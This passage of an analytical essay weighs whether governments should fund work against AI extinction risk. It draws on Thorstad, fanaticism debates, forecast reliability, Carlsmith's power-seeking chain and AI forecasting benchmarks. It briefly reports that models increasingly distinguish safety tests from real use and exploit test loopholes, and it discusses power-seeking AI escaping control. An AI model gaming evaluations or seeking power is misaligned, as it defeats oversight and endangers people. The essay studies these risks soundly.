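| Future people too, with a 1% extinction risk every century | 1 trillion | 0.001% |
| Future people too, with 10^16 expected lives | 10^16 | 0.0000001% |

For someone who expects a 20% risk in every century, then, future generations lower the threshold only about sixfold.

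*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) explains how other writers arrive at much larger values. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a billion people living on Earth at a time for a billion years, or 10^16 lives in total. He inferred that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives. Thorstad replies that this treats the whole billion years as a single risk. The risk would have to stay below about two in a million in every century for humanity to have even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting that long. Many longtermists put this century's risk at 15% to 20%. Nobody today can do much about the risk half a million years from now.

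Thorstad also objects that such estimates ignore background risk. A project that prevents one catastrophe leaves the survivors exposed to all the others. He reworked a study of a $250 billion program against pandemics, which in one of the study's models cost $18 to $50 per year of life saved. When he assumed a total risk of 20% per century and a program that worked only in this century, the cost rose to between $35,000 and $100,000, compared with roughly $100 for the best global health charities. This correction would be smaller for AI projects if AI makes up much of the total risk, as many longtermists believe.

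His last complaint is that longtermists often assume billions of people will keep being born for as long as humanity lasts, when birth rates are falling almost everywhere. Mike Geruso and Dean Spears projected that if fertility settled at about 1.66 births per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people would ever be born. Adding 30 billion to the people alive today gives a threshold of about 0.03%.

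Longtermists can reply that humanity is in a "time of perils", when the risk is high but will soon fall very low. Thorstad accepts that this could make reducing the risk enormously valuable again. If the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and then drops to 0.01% per century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 160 centuries of human life. If the dangerous period lasts fifty centuries instead, the same cut is worth a tenth of one century. He doubts that greater wisdom or wealth will reduce the risk that much, that soon. However, he leaves aside the argument that AI itself could end the dangerous period, for instance by allowing a single authority to manage every other risk. This is a large omission when discussing AI, because some people who fear a misaligned superintelligence also think an aligned one would make humanity much safer.

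In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog objects that Thorstad's calculations work only for someone almost certain that the risk will never fall close to zero. A 1% chance of a future with 10^16 people is enough to bring N to 10^14 and the threshold to one in ten million. *Extinction risk and longtermism* quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low chance of lasting a billion years.

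This objection is strong, since it is hard to see how anyone could be 99.9% sure about the next million years. But the objection makes the value of the extinction project depend mostly on a future that may be unlikely, and some philosophers think it is a mistake to let very unlikely outcomes determine a decision.

### Pascal's mugging

Their standard example is Pascal's mugging, which the philosopher Petra Kosonen discusses in the interview *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*. A stranger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to use magic to give him a thousand quadrillion happy days. Pascal is almost sure the man is lying. But if he thinks there is even a one-in-a-quadrillion chance that the promise is true, handing over the wallet gains him 1,000 happy days in expectation. If he puts the chance lower, the stranger can promise more.

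Fanaticism is the philosophers' name for the view that Pascal should pay. More exactly, it holds that for any sure benefit and any probability above zero, some finite prize is large enough to make a gamble with that probability better than the sure benefit. Kosonen's *Expected Value Fanaticism* compares a charity that will certainly save one life with one that has a 1 in 10^26 chance of saving 10^27. The second saves ten lives in expectation, so expected value favors it, although it will almost certainly save nobody. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of their paper, Greaves and MacAskill consider fanaticism one of the most pressing objections to strong longtermism.

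Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, try to answer the mugger without giving up expected value. They argue that the mugger's offer is only the most noticeable of many tiny chances at a vast reward, and that for all Pascal knows, he might win an equally vast one by keeping his wallet. This reply works when there is no reason to favor one long shot over another. But an alignment researcher can usually give some reason to think her work is more likely to help than to harm.

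In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, Bradley Monton proposes a simpler remedy, which is to treat very small probabilities as zero, however much is at stake. Nicholas J. J. Smith defended a related proposal in 2014, mainly to deal with games that have infinitely many outcomes, but it is less useful to critics of extinction research. Wilkinson (2020) notes in *In Defense of Fanaticism* that, on the reading Smith prefers, the cutoff in any gamble with finitely many outcomes lies below the probability of the least likely one, so the rule would ignore nothing in an ordinary choice between two projects.

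Ignoring small probabilities is difficult because almost any outcome becomes improbable when described in enough detail. The chance that AI kills everyone on a particular Tuesday afternoon in 2061 is minute, but someone who dismissed every such afternoon separately would dismiss extinction altogether, even if it were likely. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a way around this, which is to rank the possible outcomes from worst to best and give almost no weight to the extremes at either end. This works because dividing an outcome into more specific versions doesn't move it in the ranking.

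They still think any such rule has a serious drawback. In their main example, a dying woman holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers her a ticket for ten years that works with probability 0.999, then one for a hundred years that works with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies her reward by ten and lowers her chance of getting it by only 0.1%, so each looks worth making. After 50,000 trades, she has less than one chance in 10^21 of living another day. To avoid that result, she must at some point turn down ten times as many years because of a 0.1% drop in probability, or deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

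Wilkinson adds that anyone who rejects fanaticism must sometimes let a choice depend on events it can't affect, such as how well people lived in ancient Egypt. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise rule for ignoring small probabilities either has similarly fanatical implications or leads to circular preferences. Kosonen shows that fanaticism has problems too, because some of the principles its defenders rely on contradict each other in games with infinitely many outcomes. She judges the debate inconclusive.

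### Is the risk from AI tiny in this sense?

Critics who put the chance of extinction from AI between 0.1% and 10% don't need that debate settled, because those probabilities are too high for the proposal to apply. Monton's cutoff is about 1 in 2 quadrillion, roughly the chance that a fair coin lands tails fifty times in a row. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon set his much higher, at 1 in 10,000, because that was a 56-year-old man's chance of dying on a given day, a risk sensible people ignore. Even 0.1% is ten times Buffon's cutoff.

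A critic could answer that the relevant probability is the chance that the project prevents an extinction that would otherwise happen. In the worked example that is 0.5% × 1 in 10,000, or 1 in 2 million. This is far below Buffon's cutoff, though still a billion times above Monton's. If the legislature funded the project in two million similar worlds, it could expect to save humanity in one of them.

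But applying the cutoff to each project separately makes the value of the work depend on how the votes are grouped, and it shouldn't. Suppose a thousand projects of this kind would together reduce the risk by a tenth, from 0.5% to 0.45%. Under Buffon's cutoff, the legislature would ignore each project if it voted on them one at a time. If it voted on the whole program, it would have to take the program seriously, because the program has a 1 in 2,000 chance of preventing extinction.

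Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* distinguishes two reasons for ignoring a small probability. Someone might ignore a known chance, such as that of winning a lottery, because it is so small. Or she might ignore a small credence because it mostly reflects her uncertainty about how the world works. The second reason fits AI better, since there are no past superintelligences from which to calculate a frequency. But it is a doubt about how well the evidence supports the probability, so it belongs with the argument that the risk is unknowable.

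### What the low-probability ground needs

In the worked example, the rival project is better whenever p × r is below B / N, which is about 1 in 8 million. Either a low p or a low r can bring the product under that limit. Someone who accepts Hubinger's 10% should still choose the rival project if r is less than 1 in 820,000. Someone who puts the risk at 1 in 100,000 should choose the extinction project if it would remove more than about 1.2% of that risk.

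A critic who argues that the risk is low therefore also has to say how much of it the money could remove (r), what the same money would do about present harms, and whether future people count. If she relies mainly on a low r, she is putting present harms first because nobody knows how to make extinction less likely, not because it is improbable, and she would have to reconsider if someone found a project that worked.

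## Can the probability of AI extinction be estimated at all?

A threshold of 0.12% is useful only if we can tell whether the risk is above or below it. In July 2024, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that nobody can determine this from the published forecasts. They did not object to researchers or companies making such forecasts, but thought none was good enough for a government to act on.

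### No precedent and no theory

Narayanan and Kapoor say a forecaster can defend a probability to a sceptic by pointing to past cases, deriving it from a theory, or asking the sceptic to trust her judgment.

Insurers estimate a driver's chance of a crash from the records of similar drivers, who form the reference class. Choosing a slightly different class might change the answer by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. The choice is harder in politics. When Greece seemed about to leave the euro in 2015, no country had ever done so, but Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research produced the term "superforecaster", suggested treating a Greek exit as a failed negotiation or a withdrawal from a treaty. For AI extinction, people have used the extinction of animals, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed large numbers of people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that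 none of these helps predict whether people will build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

Even thousands of past cases may not help much in estimating the probability of an event far more extreme than any of them. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal uses a record of over 13,000 terrorist attacks whose death tolls follow a regular curve. Extending the curve to the whole human race gives a 3 in a billion chance that terrorists will cause extinction in the next 50 years. But titotal advises readers not to take this seriously, because a very slight bend in the curve could make the answer 1,000 times lower, and new weapons could make the curve obsolete.

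A theory can sometimes make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has seen an asteroid cause a global famine, but astronomers can infer how often large asteroids hit the Earth from thousands of small impacts. Data from nuclear tests help show how large an impact would darken the sky long enough to ruin agriculture. This works because asteroids follow known physical laws, whereas the risk from AI depends on what engineers invent and what governments do about it. Some researchers have tried to predict when AI will match people by assuming this will take about as much computation as a human brain uses, but even a correct date would not show whether people would lose control of AI.

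The remaining basis for an estimate is judgment, and Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers." In the 2022 tournament, forecasts of human extinction from AI varied widely, and participants' written reasons for them were mostly speculation. One was that an AI might accidentally wipe out humanity by cooling the planet to help its computers run faster.

### Scoring a forecaster on rare events

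A forecaster who can't explain her estimate might still deserve trust if her past forecasts were accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that, because of how forecasters are scored, a good record shows very little about how accurately someone forecasts rare events.

The Brier score is (p − y)², where p is the probability the forecaster gave and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The logarithmic score, written as a penalty, is −ln(q), where q is the probability she gave to what actually happened. Lower is better for both. *Accurate Prediction of Electoral Outcomes* (2017) points out that they differ most at the extremes, because the logarithmic penalty grows without limit as a forecaster becomes more confident in the wrong answer, while the Brier score cannot exceed 1.

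Suppose an event has a one-in-a-million chance of happening. One forecaster says so, and another says 1%.

| Forecast | Brier, no event | Logarithmic, no event | Brier, event | Logarithmic, event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 0.000000000001 | 0.000001 | 1.00 | 13.8 |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 4.6 |

A forecaster who gives a one-in-a-million event a 1% chance overestimates it 10,000-fold, but because the event almost never happens, the error usually adds only 0.0001 to their Brier score, where lower is better. Saying 60% when the true chance is 50% adds 0.01 on average, a hundred times as much. Someone who is slightly better at predicting elections can therefore outscore a rival while greatly overestimating the chance of rare disasters.

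Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this with two imaginary forecasters, F and G. Each forecasts a different set of events, whose true probabilities range evenly from 0 to 100%. Both know the true probabilities and report them, except that G reports 1% for any event less likely than that. F is the better forecaster, but how many forecasts would it take to be 95% sure that F's score is better?

G's floor affects only one event in a hundred. On those events it worsens the expected score by about 0.01 under the logarithmic rule and 0.0001 under the Brier rule. Averaged over all events, the gap shrinks to about 0.0001 and 0.000001. Chance has a far larger effect on scores. The variance of a single score is about 0.1, so chance typically moves an average over N forecasts by √(0.1 / N). For this to be much smaller than the gap, N has to be around a hundred million under the logarithmic rule and around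 a trillion under the Brier rule. In general, for a floor of ε, the required N grows as 1/ε⁴ and 1/ε⁶ respectively.

They go too far in concluding that nobody could ever detect a forecaster who systematically overestimates tail risks (very unlikely disasters). Most of the luck in the example comes from giving F and G different events, but real tournaments usually give everyone the same questions. On shared questions, about 100,000 forecasts would be enough to detect this under either score, and only about 1,000 of those would concern the rare events on which F and G disagree.

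An investigator can also ignore the scores and count how many of the events happened. If G gave a 1% chance to each of 300 events whose real chance was one in a million, almost certainly none of them would happen. If 1% were right, there would be only a 5% chance that none happened. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) treats grouping results by forecast in this way as sound. For forecasts of quantities, such as the size of a flood, *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) accepts that standard scores can't identify a forecaster who is wrong about the extremes, and proposes checking forecasts of extremes separately.

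These checks need hundreds of observable rare events, and extinction isn't one of them. A forecaster who passed them on floods and election upsets might still be wrong about superintelligence, because the subjects have so little in common. Narayanan and Kapoor's case therefore depends more on the missing reference class than on the trillion forecasts. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock had conceded part of this case before the 2022 tournament began. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), they wrote that tournaments were poorly suited to producing usable forecasts of existential risk, because feedback is slow and good short-term proxies are hard to find.

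The tournament used reciprocal scoring to get around the delay. This method rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will say, and it has worked about as well as ordinary scoring on questions such as the effects of Covid policies. It assumes that people who work harder get closer to the truth, and so to each other's answers. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this holds when there is little evidence to find. They also worry that future participants will start from the published medians.

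### Which way the errors run

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect the estimates are too high. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and that belief makes it easy to imagine AI ending the world too. In AI safety circles, they say, a high probability of doom has become a sign of commitment. A few elections would expose an election forecaster's consistent bias, but these groups get no such correction.

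titotal adds a mistake that can feel like modesty. Asked about the Yellowstone supervolcano, someone who knows nothing about volcanoes might say 5% over 50 years, because 99% confidence that it won't erupt seems arrogant. The best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so his caution has made him wrong by a factor of 700.

Narayanan and Kapoor also give a weaker reason. They say that an unsure forecaster should report the high end of her range, because the logarithmic score penalizes underestimates of rare events so severely. But suppose she thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million. Her best report is the average, about 0.5%. That is also the probability she should assign to the event if she doesn't know which figure is right, so she isn't exaggerating.

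Narayanan and Kapoor admit in a footnote that forecasters may also have reasons to underestimate the risk. They find those reasons less persuasive and set them aside because, in their view, people who want to restrict AI development must justify their numbers. But who has to justify a policy has no bearing on whether the estimates are too high or too low. titotal mentions two biases that lower estimates: people expect the future to resemble the present, and they avoid information that would frighten them. *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022) raises the opposite worry about scoring, that current measures don't sufficiently penalize forecasters who ignore tail risks. The complaint applies to the Brier score, since someone who says zero for a 1% event also loses only 0.0001 on average.

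### Forecasting without a precedent

Forecasters object that people often have to judge unprecedented events, and sometimes do it well. A product manager at the forecasting website Metaculus cited Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In mid-December 2021, while commentators were calling an invasion unlikely, the site's users collectively put the chance that Russia would invade by the end of 2022 at 34%. They raised it to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, and Russia invaded on 24 February. The users did not derive those figures from any single reference class. But countries had invaded their neighbors before, satellites could photograph the troops, and the answer came within weeks, none of which is true of AI extinction.

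She also argued that numbers help people say what would change their minds. Suppose one person puts AI existential risk at one in a million and another at 10%, and then an AI-assisted cyberattack shuts down the American power grid for a day. The first person might move to one in a thousand and the second only to 10.2%, having already expected something like it. These changes show that the two disagree about the next few years, and people can check who is right about those years even if nobody can check the original numbers.

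Another way to make an estimate easier to examine is to divide it into steps. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith did this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). For a catastrophe by 2070, he requires that:

1. people become able to build AI systems that plan strategically and outperform the best humans at powerful skills such as research and persuasion;
2. they have strong incentives to build them;
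3. it is much harder to build aligned systems than misaligned ones that people would still want to use;
4. some of the misaligned systems seek power in damaging ways;
5. this grows until humanity permanently loses power;
6. the loss amounts to an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith gave each step a probability, assuming the earlier ones had happened, then multiplied them. He first got about 5% and later raised his estimate to above 10%. Six steps at 60% each would also give about 5%. The estimate covers any permanent loss of power, so the figure for extinction alone would be lower.

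The numbers are still judgments, but a critic can dispute them one at a time. For example, Carlsmith worries that competition would push companies to cut corners and release a dangerous system. He also notes that drug companies compete without abandoning safety, perhaps because of regulation and legal liability. Someone who expects equally strict rules for AI can lower the probability of such a release and see how much the overall estimate falls.

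Multiplying a long chain of probabilities can give an estimate that is too high or too low. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver assumed that Donald Trump had a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages of the Republican nomination race, which gave him a 2% chance of winning the nomination, but Trump won it. titotal thinks Silver's most likely mistake was to overlook the connections between stages, since a candidate who survives the early ones is probably stronger than he looked. Carlsmith's probabilities allow for such connections in principle, but when estimating a later step, it is hard to imagine vividly enough that the first four have already happened.

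The opposite warning came from a health economist who asked 42 people interested in AI risk to estimate the probability of similar steps, without setting a date for the technology's arrival. Multiplying the average answers gave a risk of 18.7%. He then drew one person's answer at random for each step, multiplied those, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3%, and around 5% were 50% or higher. A single very low answer makes the whole product low, and high answers elsewhere can't make up for it because no step can exceed 100%. His headline figure of 1.6% was a geometric mean, which gives very low results much more influence than an ordinary average does.

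He was right that an average can hide two very different possibilities, but 1.6% is the wrong figure to use in an expected-value calculation. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy, with a 0.1% risk of extinction, or hard, with a 20% risk. The geometric mean of those risks is 1.4%, but anyone who doesn't know which case is true faces a risk of about 10%, just as someone who picks at random between two glasses, one of them poisoned, has a 50% chance of drinking poison. Finding out whether alignment is easy or hard would be very valuable, but until someone does, the ordinary average is the right probability to use.

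### How the 2022 forecasters have done so far

By September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 short-term questions out of the 172 in its 2022 tournament. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups were too cautious about AI, the superforecasters much more so.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI score on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
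| AI score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Each figure is the probability that the group gave to what actually happened. The gap favors people who think the superforecasters' 0.38% for AI extinction is too low, since sceptics' arguments often depend on AI advancing slowly. But the gap comes from only four questions, and a group can predict faster progress without understanding the danger. Experts also overestimated progress in green technology. They forecast that clean hydrogen would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters forecast $4.50, but it actually cost $7.50. Experts may tend to expect fast progress in their own field, and for AI that expectation turned out to be right.

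The experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. This weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's suggestion that anyone who trusts these forecasts at all should prefer the superforecasters'. But another result supports their main argument. Participants who did better on the short-term questions were neither more nor less worried about the long-term risks, so their records so far give no reason to prefer either the experts' 3% or the superforecasters' 0.38%.

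Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. That supports the critics, although many of the questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which suit such formulas. Defenders of forecasting can point out that the group median was much more accurate than a typical individual. Narayanan and Kapoor had questioned whether combining forecasts would help if all the forecasters had the same biases. Combining them did help on these questions, but the AI results show that a whole group can be wrong in the same direction.

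### AI forecasters

In October 2025, superforecasters were still ahead of the best language models on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test of forecasting, according to Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger's *How well can large language models predict the future?* By July 2026, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputed the comparison in *Not So Fast*. It objected that the human forecasts dated from 2024 and came from people working largely alone, and that the leading systems might be copying prices from prediction markets.

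Metaculus runs a contest between bots and an up-to-date team of ten human professionals. The professionals led a team of the ten best bots by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 but by only 0.26 points in summer 2026, a lead that could easily be luck. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

These results concern questions that resolve within months. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* notes that there is much less evidence about long-term, society-wide or very strange events. Two AI forecasters put the chance of a US–China treaty to slow AI at 1% and 2.2%. Scott Alexander, who wrote the post and whose allies are working for such a treaty, decided that the question was probably outside the forecasters' competence, and he admits that this was inconsistent.

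By November, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) had narrowed down what remains unknown. One open question is how well AI systems can make conditional forecasts, such as how a new law would change the crime rate. A legislature choosing between projects needs such forecasts to estimate r, the fraction of the risk that a project would remove. About a year earlier, AI systems had done significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The Forecasting Research Institute now tests AI systems on the strategy game Freeciv, where researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens.

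Another open question is whether AI can forecast AI progress. AI solved a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, before the end of 2026. That summer, leading human and AI forecasters had given this only a 5% chance.

Long-range forecasts may even get worse as models improve. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, gave models the first 60 steps of 50 simulated epidemics and asked for forecasts up to 210 steps ahead. In every epidemic, cases grew exponentially until a public-health intervention brought them down. More capable models made worse forecasts because they extended the growth more aggressively. When growth before the drop was linear, the more capable models made better forecasts. In a test on Brazilian inflation in the 1980s, one model's answer included the possibility that a currency reform might stop the rise, but its forecast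 still followed the trend and was too high by a factor of about seven million.

The Brier score did not reveal this failure in the strategy-game tests, because it measured only how well forecasts predicted whether a quantity would pass a chosen threshold, not how far off they were. Growth in AI capabilities may also be accelerating, and a forecast for 2100 depends heavily on whether that continues. A model that matches superforecasters on next month's events could therefore be badly wrong about extinction. This is a reason for caution about the AI models' 12.3% estimate of a major AI catastrophe by 2100.

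### A number or a word

Within a week of Hubinger's warning, the programmer Jake Gold published *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (2026). Like Ball, he complained that no data support Hubinger's figure. He thinks researchers should explain what could go wrong and leave out the percentage.

People usually defend rough numbers by arguing that words are worse. "A serious chance" might mean 2% to one listener and 40% to another, and the speaker can later claim to have meant either. Giving a number commits the speaker to something, but it doesn't commit Hubinger to very much, because if humanity is still here in 2036, he can point out that he always thought survival much more likely than extinction. A forecaster becomes accountable only by making many forecasts, including some about events that would come before a disaster, such as an AI evading its developers' control.

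People also misread numbers. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the probability of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor cite this as evidence that percentages don't communicate clearly. But they use a number to explain their surprise, saying that her figure was about a thousand times too high for that label. This implies that a techno-optimist's estimate should be no higher than roughly 0.015%, a point that would be hard to make as clearly in words.

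Much of Gold's complaint would disappear if researchers gave a range and said how little evidence supports it. "Between 0.1% and 20%, mostly from my own judgment" would mislead fewer people than "10%", though it is less quotable.

### Unreliable or impossible

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimates of the probability of AI extinction are unreliable, meaning that they could easily be far from the truth. This is a weaker claim than saying the probability is impossible to estimate, which would be true only if the evidence gave no reason to prefer any number to any other. They largely agree that people can give probabilities to unique events, describe the lack of a reference class as a matter of degree, and allow that the forecasts could improve. They also suspect that the estimates are inflated, which assumes that some numbers are better than others.

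The stronger claim, that the probability can't be estimated at all, is hard to defend. AI can't be more likely to kill everyone by 2030 than by 2100. Evidence that AI agents can escape their developers' control should raise the estimate, and evidence that robots will need human mechanics for another century should lower it. Someone can accept all this and still give a range as wide as 0.01% to 10%.

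Whether such a wide range is useful depends on the decision. In the earlier comparison with a rival project, a project that would remove a hundredth of the extinction risk does more good if p is above 0.0012%, so it is the better choice anywhere between 0.01% and 10%. If it would remove only a millionth of the risk, the threshold is 12%, and the rival does more good throughout the range. The uncertainty about p affects the choice only for projects in between, such as one that would remove a ten-thousandth of the risk, where the threshold is 0.12%.

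## If the probability is unknown, should the risk get no weight?

If a legislator leaves the risk of extinction out of the budget because she can't tell whether it is 0.01% or 10%, the effect in the threshold calculation is the same as setting p to zero. Zero is also an estimate, and a very confident one. If the evidence is too weak to support 10%, it is also too weak to support zero.

Suppose the legislator thinks the risk is probably one in a million but sees a 2% chance that it is 12%. Her average estimate is about 0.24%, twice the 0.12% threshold in the earlier example. To disregard the risk, she would have to be about 99% sure that the high figure is wrong, and an argument that nobody knows the probability gives her no reason to be that sure.

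The argument from "no reliable number" to "no weight" therefore needs another premise. This could be a principle about what governments may impose on people, a claim that there are too many mere possibilities to consider, or a rule for making decisions without probabilities.

### What a government may impose

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a government must be able to justify its use of power to the public, and that it should not limit people's freedom because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject." Their example is a restriction on open models, which anyone can download and modify. It would burden the people and companies who benefit from these models in order to guard against a danger that others merely suspect.

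This principle can apply even when the controversial belief is true. Most liberals think a government may not ban Sunday work on the ground that God forbids it, even if God does forbid it. Similarly, Hubinger could be right about the 10% and still lack the kind of reason that justifies a ban.

However, the principle is about limits on freedom. It applies to a ban on training powerful models, but hardly to a choice between two research grants, since taxpayers pay the same amount either way. Narayanan and Kapoor do want governments to act, and they recommend policies that would be helpful on balance even if the risk were negligible. But the risk of extinction doesn't affect whether a policy passes this test. A project whose only benefit was to make extinction less likely would fail even if the true risk were 12%.

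The argument also depends on which belief has to be beyond reasonable rejection. Reasonable people can reject Hubinger's 10%, but it is harder to reject the weaker claim that a machine more capable than people might be very dangerous and that nobody has shown otherwise. Governments restrict people on similar grounds. A drug company has to show that a new medicine is safe before selling it, and the regulator doesn't first have to estimate how many patients it would kill. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that medicines have a long record of harming people, whereas no superintelligence has ever existed.

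Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict AI. Environmental policy offers a precedent for the opposite rule. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists agreed in 1998 on the Wingspread statement, which puts the burden on whoever proposes an activity that threatens health or the environment. Narayanan and Kapoor start from the government's interference with a company, whereas the Wingspread group started from the company's interference with everyone else. A presumption of liberty is strongest for conduct that doesn't endanger other people, and the two sides disagree about whether building a superintelligence would endanger them.

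A burden of proof doesn't affect how large the risk is. If a court acquits a man of theft for lack of proof, a jeweler may still hesitate to give him the keys to the shop. Similarly, if advocates of a ban fail to meet their burden, the legislature has a reason not to pass the ban, but it doesn't follow that the legislature should cut research on preventing extinction.

Narayanan and Kapoor write that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. One reader asked in a comment under the essay how they could be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk. They could answer that it is often easier to tell whether something raises a risk than how large the risk is. A doctor knows that smoking makes cancer more likely without knowing a particular patient's chance of getting it. But they left their argument that restrictions increase the risk for a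 later essay, and alignment researchers can use the same reasoning to say that their own work lowers the risk, whatever its size.

The reader also suggested that policies should do more good than harm if the risk is high. Some measures, such as better defenses against engineered diseases, might pass both tests. The legislature would still have to decide whether to adopt measures that pass only one.

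### Mere possibilities

Narayanan and Kapoor point out that governments don't worry much about an alien invasion either. Anyone can invent a catastrophe, and a government that prepared for every one would have no time or money for anything else. This might seem to justify ignoring any danger that is merely possible.

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson examined this problem in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things* (2005), an article on nanotechnology, the engineering of materials and devices at the scale of molecules. Critics feared that nanotechnology would lead to mind control or self-replicating machines that replaced humanity, and nobody could say how likely that was. Hansson calls their reasoning a mere possibility argument: A can lead to B, B would be bad, so nobody should do A. He agrees that people can make up as many of these arguments as they like, because almost any action could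 start a chain of events that ends in war.

He still thinks some of them should decide the matter. Suppose a visitor to an arms factory picks up a newly finished pistol, puts it to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun. Someone warns him that it could be loaded. There is no reason to think it is, but he should still put it down. The warning is decisive partly because he would gain so little by ignoring it. A warning that tiny devices for carrying drugs to diseased organs could prove toxic after many years would be a much less persuasive reason not to develop them. They could also cure people whom existing treatments can't.

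Hansson proposes two tests for separating the serious arguments from the others. An argument fails the test of alternative effects if the same action could just as plausibly have an opposite effect that matters at least as much. For example, armies might attack each other with insect-sized flying robots, but they might also use them to gather intelligence, which could make war less likely. An argument fails the test of alternative causes if the bad result is just as plausible without the action. Some critics said nanotechnology would widen the gap between rich and poor, but almost any useful invention might do that, so it isn't a reason to oppose nanotechnology in particular.

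Hansson's article isn't about AI, but its tests are easy to apply to AI risks. Somebody could argue that a law against deepfakes might cause human extinction by provoking a political crisis that ended in nuclear war. Having no such law might do the same, so the argument fails the test of alternative causes. The alien invasion fails it too, because neither project before the legislature makes an invasion more plausible. Extinction caused by a superintelligence passes, since it can't happen unless somebody builds one, and companies have announced investments of hundreds of billions of dollars in data centers for more capable systems.

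The test of alternative effects is harder to pass. A superintelligence might save humanity from a pandemic that would otherwise kill everyone. If that is as plausible as a superintelligence killing everyone, the mere possibility of extinction is no reason to ban it forever. But the legislature could also compare building it now with building it after ten more years of alignment research. Most of the benefits would still come after the delay, though too late for some people. The result therefore depends on which action is being tested. For a grant to alignment researchers, the opposite effect to consider is that it might speed up the race to superintelligence.

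The tests have a weakness when people know very little. Hansson lets an opposite possibility defeat the original one even if nobody can tell which is more plausible. An opponent could then defeat almost any warning by inventing an opposite possibility. Evidence makes that harder, and *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic* recommends combining science with the analysis of arguments. The paper also makes a complaint much like that of AI's critics, that speculative scenarios in the ethics of brain science have taken attention from patient care.

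There is some evidence of this kind for AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which over 100 experts helped to prepare, reports that AI models now more often distinguish safety tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. This gives the warning about misaligned AI a basis that a warning about aliens lacks, though it doesn't show that AI will kill anyone. However, the tests for whether a warning deserves any weight don't determine how much it deserves.

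### Three rules for a range of probabilities

A legislator who can't defend a single probability might use a range of probabilities, called an imprecise credence. Suppose hers runs from one in a million to 12%. As before, the extinction project would remove a ten-thousandth of the risk to 8.2 billion people, and the rival project would certainly prevent present harm as bad as 1,000 deaths.

| Project | Lives saved if p is 1 in a million | Lives saved if p is 12% | Largest regret |
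|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction project | 0.8 | 98,400 | 999 |
| Rival project | 1,000 | 1,000 | 97,400 |

The figures for lives saved by the extinction project are expected values. Regret is the difference between what the legislator's choice achieves and what the better choice would have achieved at the same probability.

If she follows maximin and picks the project with the higher worst-case expectation, she should fund the rival, because 1,000 is more than 0.8. If she minimizes her largest possible regret, she should fund the extinction project, because its largest regret is 999 lives, compared with 97,400 for the rival. A more permissive rule allows any option that is best on at least one probability in the range, so she may fund either.

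Each of the first two rules makes her act as if she knew the probability, though she had said she didn't. Maximin makes her act as if p were one in a million, the bottom of her range. Narayanan and Kapoor's test of whether a policy would help even if the risk were negligible works in much the same way. With two projects like these, minimizing regret makes her act as if p were the midpoint of her range, about 6%. If she lowered the top of the range from 12% to 0.2%, the midpoint would fall to 0.1%, just below the threshold, and the rule would favor the rival. Her choice under this rule therefore depends heavily on the highest estimate she takes seriously, which probably has the least evidence behind it.

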